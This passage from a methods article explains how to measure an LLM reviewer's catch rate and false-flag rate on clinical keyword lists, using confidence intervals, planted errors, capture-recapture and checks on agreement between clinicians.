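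The estimate is still imprecise. Six errors in a sample of 60 are consistent with an error rate of about 5% to 20% among the approved terms, so the catch rate could be from about 25% to 59%. Without this interval, readers might conclude that a reviewer with a 50% catch rate is better than one with 40%, when the difference could easily be due to chance.

A sample that contains no errors needs an interval as well. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit when *n* observations include no events. At 95% confidence, it is:

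upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", which sets the limit at 3 ÷ *n*.

| Approved terms checked, none wrong | True error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If clinicians check 60 approved terms and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or nine of the 178 approved terms. That limit falls to seven terms if the calculation accounts for the sample covering a third of the approved list. A sample of 60 would still reveal the reviewer's mistakes in the running example, because it would contain six wrong terms on average. A sample of ten would contain no wrong terms about a third of the time.

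These limits assume random sampling. If the team picks familiar terms because they are quick to judge, the sample may well look better than the full list.

### Planting wrong terms

Natural errors can be too scarce to measure a catch rate well. The example list has only 30 wrong terms, and errors are far rarer in other tasks. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 4,418 replies from mental health chatbots, of which only 87 contained a hallucination. To get more errors, researchers can add terms they know are wrong. With about 100 planted terms, the 95% interval for a catch rate near 50% is roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points.

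The test must also include correct terms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows what can happen without them, using records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct records, each with one clinical error such as a wrong dose or a skipped laboratory test, and had six open models judge the faulty and correct versions separately.

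When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. If the test had included only faulty records, the models would have appeared to catch roughly half of the errors. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they flagged only 7% of the correct records, and their flag rate was 68 to 81 percentage points higher for the faulty versions.

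A keyword test can use the same design by pairing each planted term with a similar one that belongs on the list. These invented pairs suit the earlier study of long-term high blood pressure:

| Kind of error | Planted wrong term | Matching right term |
|---|---|---|
| Different condition | ocular hypertension (high pressure in the eye) | systemic hypertension |
| Too broad | vascular disease | hypertensive vascular disease |
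| Ambiguous abbreviation | HT (often "height") | HTN |
| Outside the definition | gestational hypertension (arises in pregnancy) | resistant hypertension |

A reviewer that rejects every unfamiliar phrase would flag both columns. Ghafouri also included 60 records with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the models were not reacting to the editing itself. The equivalent for keywords is a trivial variant of a correct term, such as "hypertension, essential".

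It is better to spread the planted terms over several reviews, with one or two in each batch of ten, to keep the test closer to normal use. Putting a hundred of them into one review would raise the share of wrong terms on the example list from 15% to 43%, and a model might become stricter when so many terms are wrong.

### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

Planted errors are not a random sample of models' mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into models' answers to medical questions to see whether standard scoring criteria would detect them. Two models had to agree that a type of error, such as a wrong dose, could apply to an answer before another model inserted it. A program then checked the edit, and a model judge had to confirm that the intended error was present and could affect the patient's care. The researchers discarded any answer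 that failed these checks twice.

The process produces clear test cases, but the final set includes only errors that one model could write on purpose and another could confirm. GPT-4o accepted "vomiting" for nausea, so it would be unlikely to offer that term if asked for a wrong one. A test built this way may therefore leave out the errors that generator and reviewer share, which are the ones most likely to survive a real review. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors are less representative of the errors in real model outputs.

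An error's wording can also reveal it. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a model insert contradictions into scientific papers and asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters thought 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A keyword has no surrounding sentences, but a formal phrase can still stand out in a list of clinicians' shorthand.

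Planted errors can be hard to find, and their difficulty depends on their source. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test with errors inserted into scientific papers, the best models identified no more than 39.1% of them. Errors from GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because Gemini filtered out fewer of the easy ones. Catch rates from different sets of planted terms should therefore not be compared with each other.

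Someone also needs to read every planted term. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of model-written wrong answers that a faulty generation setting had spoiled. Four robustness checks missed the problem because they measured only the judge's overall behavior. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, pairs of clinical reviewers read 117 of the altered answers, and only about 80% of their verdicts were that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. If a fifth of the planted keywords were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would appear to miss 20% of the errors.

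The terms assumed to be correct need checking for the same reason. Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that compared each claim with search results. It found about 78% of the inserted errors but flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so the flags could have marked real mistakes or been false alarms.

The best test terms are probably those that clinicians rejected on the generator's earlier lists. These are natural errors with known verdicts, and the reviewer may make some of the same ones. The clinicians need to have checked the whole list or a random sample of it. If they checked only the terms a reviewer flagged, the collection would again leave out errors the reviewer tends to miss. A team with enough of these terms can report separate catch rates for natural and planted errors, and use the gap to judge how far to discount the rate for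 planted errors.

### Estimating how many terms are missing

Researchers can also test whether the reviewer notices omissions by removing correct terms from the list and counting how many it restores. Models may do worse on this test than at finding wrong terms added to the list. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), model judges found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into reports, but they undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

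This test covers only terms that the researchers already know. To estimate how many correct terms are missing from every list, they can borrow capture-recapture, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to literature searches, a task similar to writing keyword lists.

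The method compares two lists of right terms. If a second list contains most of the terms on the first, there are probably few others to find. A small overlap suggests that many terms are missing from both. Suppose the generator's list has 170 right terms, a second list has 150, and 130 appear on both. The simplest estimate of the total is:

170 × 150 ÷ 130 = 196

*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the estimate, which works better in small samples. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, and here it also gives 196. The two lists together contain 170 + 150 − 130 = 190 different right terms, so the estimate implies that about six are missing from both.

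In the invented example, however, there are 220 right terms in all, so 30 are missing from both lists. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that a term on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. If that were true, the lists would share about 116 terms (170 × 150 ÷ 220) instead of 130. Obvious terms such as "high blood pressure" are likely to be on both lists, and an unusual local abbreviation is likely to be on neither. Using the estimate gives a recall of 87% for the first list, but its true recall is 77%.

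*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem with disease registers and recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to show whether they depend on each other. For a keyword list, the third source could be phrases someone collected from real notes. Two runs of the same model would be a particularly poor choice of sources, since they are likely to miss the same terms.

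The bias goes the other way when clinicians see the model's list and write down only the terms it lacks, because the overlap is then close to zero and the estimate is far too high. Clinicians therefore need to write their list without seeing the model's. Wrong terms also need to be removed from both lists before estimating, because they seldom match and would inflate the estimate. The result from two model-written lists is safest to report as a rough minimum.

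### How far to trust the clinicians' verdicts

All these measurements depend on the reference standard, and clinicians tend to disagree most about the items that a reviewer is supposed to catch. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement for summaries of hospital stays. For each of 13,290 statements from 100 patients' summaries, three clinicians judged whether the patient's records supported it, failed to support it or did not address it.

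For short statements from model-written summaries, the results were:

| Statements | Agreement between clinicians | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 0.88 |
| At least one clinician chose "supported" | 88.7% | 0.88 |
| At least one clinician chose "not supported" | 34.0% | 0.09 |

Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance, as kappa does, but is less sensitive to how common each verdict is.

Random error alone could explain part of this gap. Suppose three clinicians judge the 200 keywords and each misjudges a random 5% of them, with the same error rate for right and wrong terms. Two clinicians would agree on about 89% of the terms that at least one of the three accepts, but on only about 65% of the terms that at least one rejects. The second figure is lower because it leaves out the terms that all three accepted but includes every right term that someone rejected by mistake. The 34% in *VeriFact*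 is much lower than 65%, so the unsupported statements were probably also harder to judge. Some of the disagreement was about which negative label to use, and reviewers of a keyword list could disagree in the same way over "exclude" and "cannot tell".

Disagreement between clinicians about which terms are wrong makes the catch rate less reliable, because its denominator is the number of terms marked wrong in the reference standard. If clinicians agree that 170 terms are right but disagree about many of the other 30, the false-flag rate will be fairly reliable and the catch rate much less so. A paper that reports only a single figure for agreement between clinicians doesn't show this, because easy approvals dominate the figure.

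Chung and colleagues settled most disagreements by majority vote. Where all three clinicians differed, two more judged the statement, and discussion resolved any remaining disagreements. Their checking system, also called VeriFact, agreed with the final verdicts on up to 92.7% of statements. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, so Chung and colleagues suggest that the system does better than the average clinician at this task.

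The comparison favors the system. Its 92.7% was for full sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for shorter statements, on which the system reached 88.8%. More importantly, a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If three clinicians and a model each judge 90% of terms correctly and make their mistakes independently, any two clinicians will agree on 82% of the terms, but the model will agree with the clinicians' majority verdict on 88%. The model would look better than the clinicians without being more accurate. A fair test would score each clinician against the majority verdict of the others.

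*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a similar pattern for summaries of cancer research. Agreement between the experts who checked individual facts was only 0.36 to 0.43, while a panel of models reached a kappa of 0.67 with the panel of experts. The researchers left out the 13% of facts labelled "unable to judge" and those that only one expert judged. Excluding doubtful facts like these can make the rest easier for both experts and models to judge.

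Expertise doesn't guarantee a good reference standard. Hussain and colleagues had 233 people look for errors in chatbot replies and kept only the 55 whose F1 score was at least 0.2. Those 55 still averaged only 0.54. Licensed mental health providers scored 0.43, below patients (0.62) and the general public (0.67). The groups were small and some people saw very few errors, so the ranking may not hold, but one person's judgments would have been a weak standard.

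### What healthcare studies usually check

Most published tests of model judges in healthcare have had little human checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies from 2023 to early 2026. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 studies reported no test for bias, and only two tested whether a judge favored its own output. None checked whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time, and about 40% did not report their prompts.

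OpenAI's GPT models served as judges in 36 of the studies and were the only judges in 27 of them. Li and colleagues warn that high agreement between a generator and a judge from the same family can reflect "shared ignorance".

The counts may be incomplete. Before anyone read the titles, a keyword filter removed 11,006 of the 11,727 records from the review's database search. Sixteen of the 49 studies came from a supplementary search through citations, preprints and conference proceedings.

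### What a paper should report

Li and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model versions, access dates and settings, and measuring agreement between experts before comparing them with the judge. For a keyword list, a paper should give:

- the definition of the concept, the text to be searched and the rule for borderline terms
- both models' versions, dates, settings and full prompts, and what the reviewer could see besides the list
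- the number of right and wrong terms among those approved and those flagged, or the sample sizes behind an estimate
- the catch rate and false-flag rate with intervals, separately for natural and planted errors
- how many clinicians judged the terms, what they could see, and how often they agreed on right and on wrong terms
- precision and recall before and after the review, with the method for finding missing terms
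- how many patients or notes the list matched before and after the review
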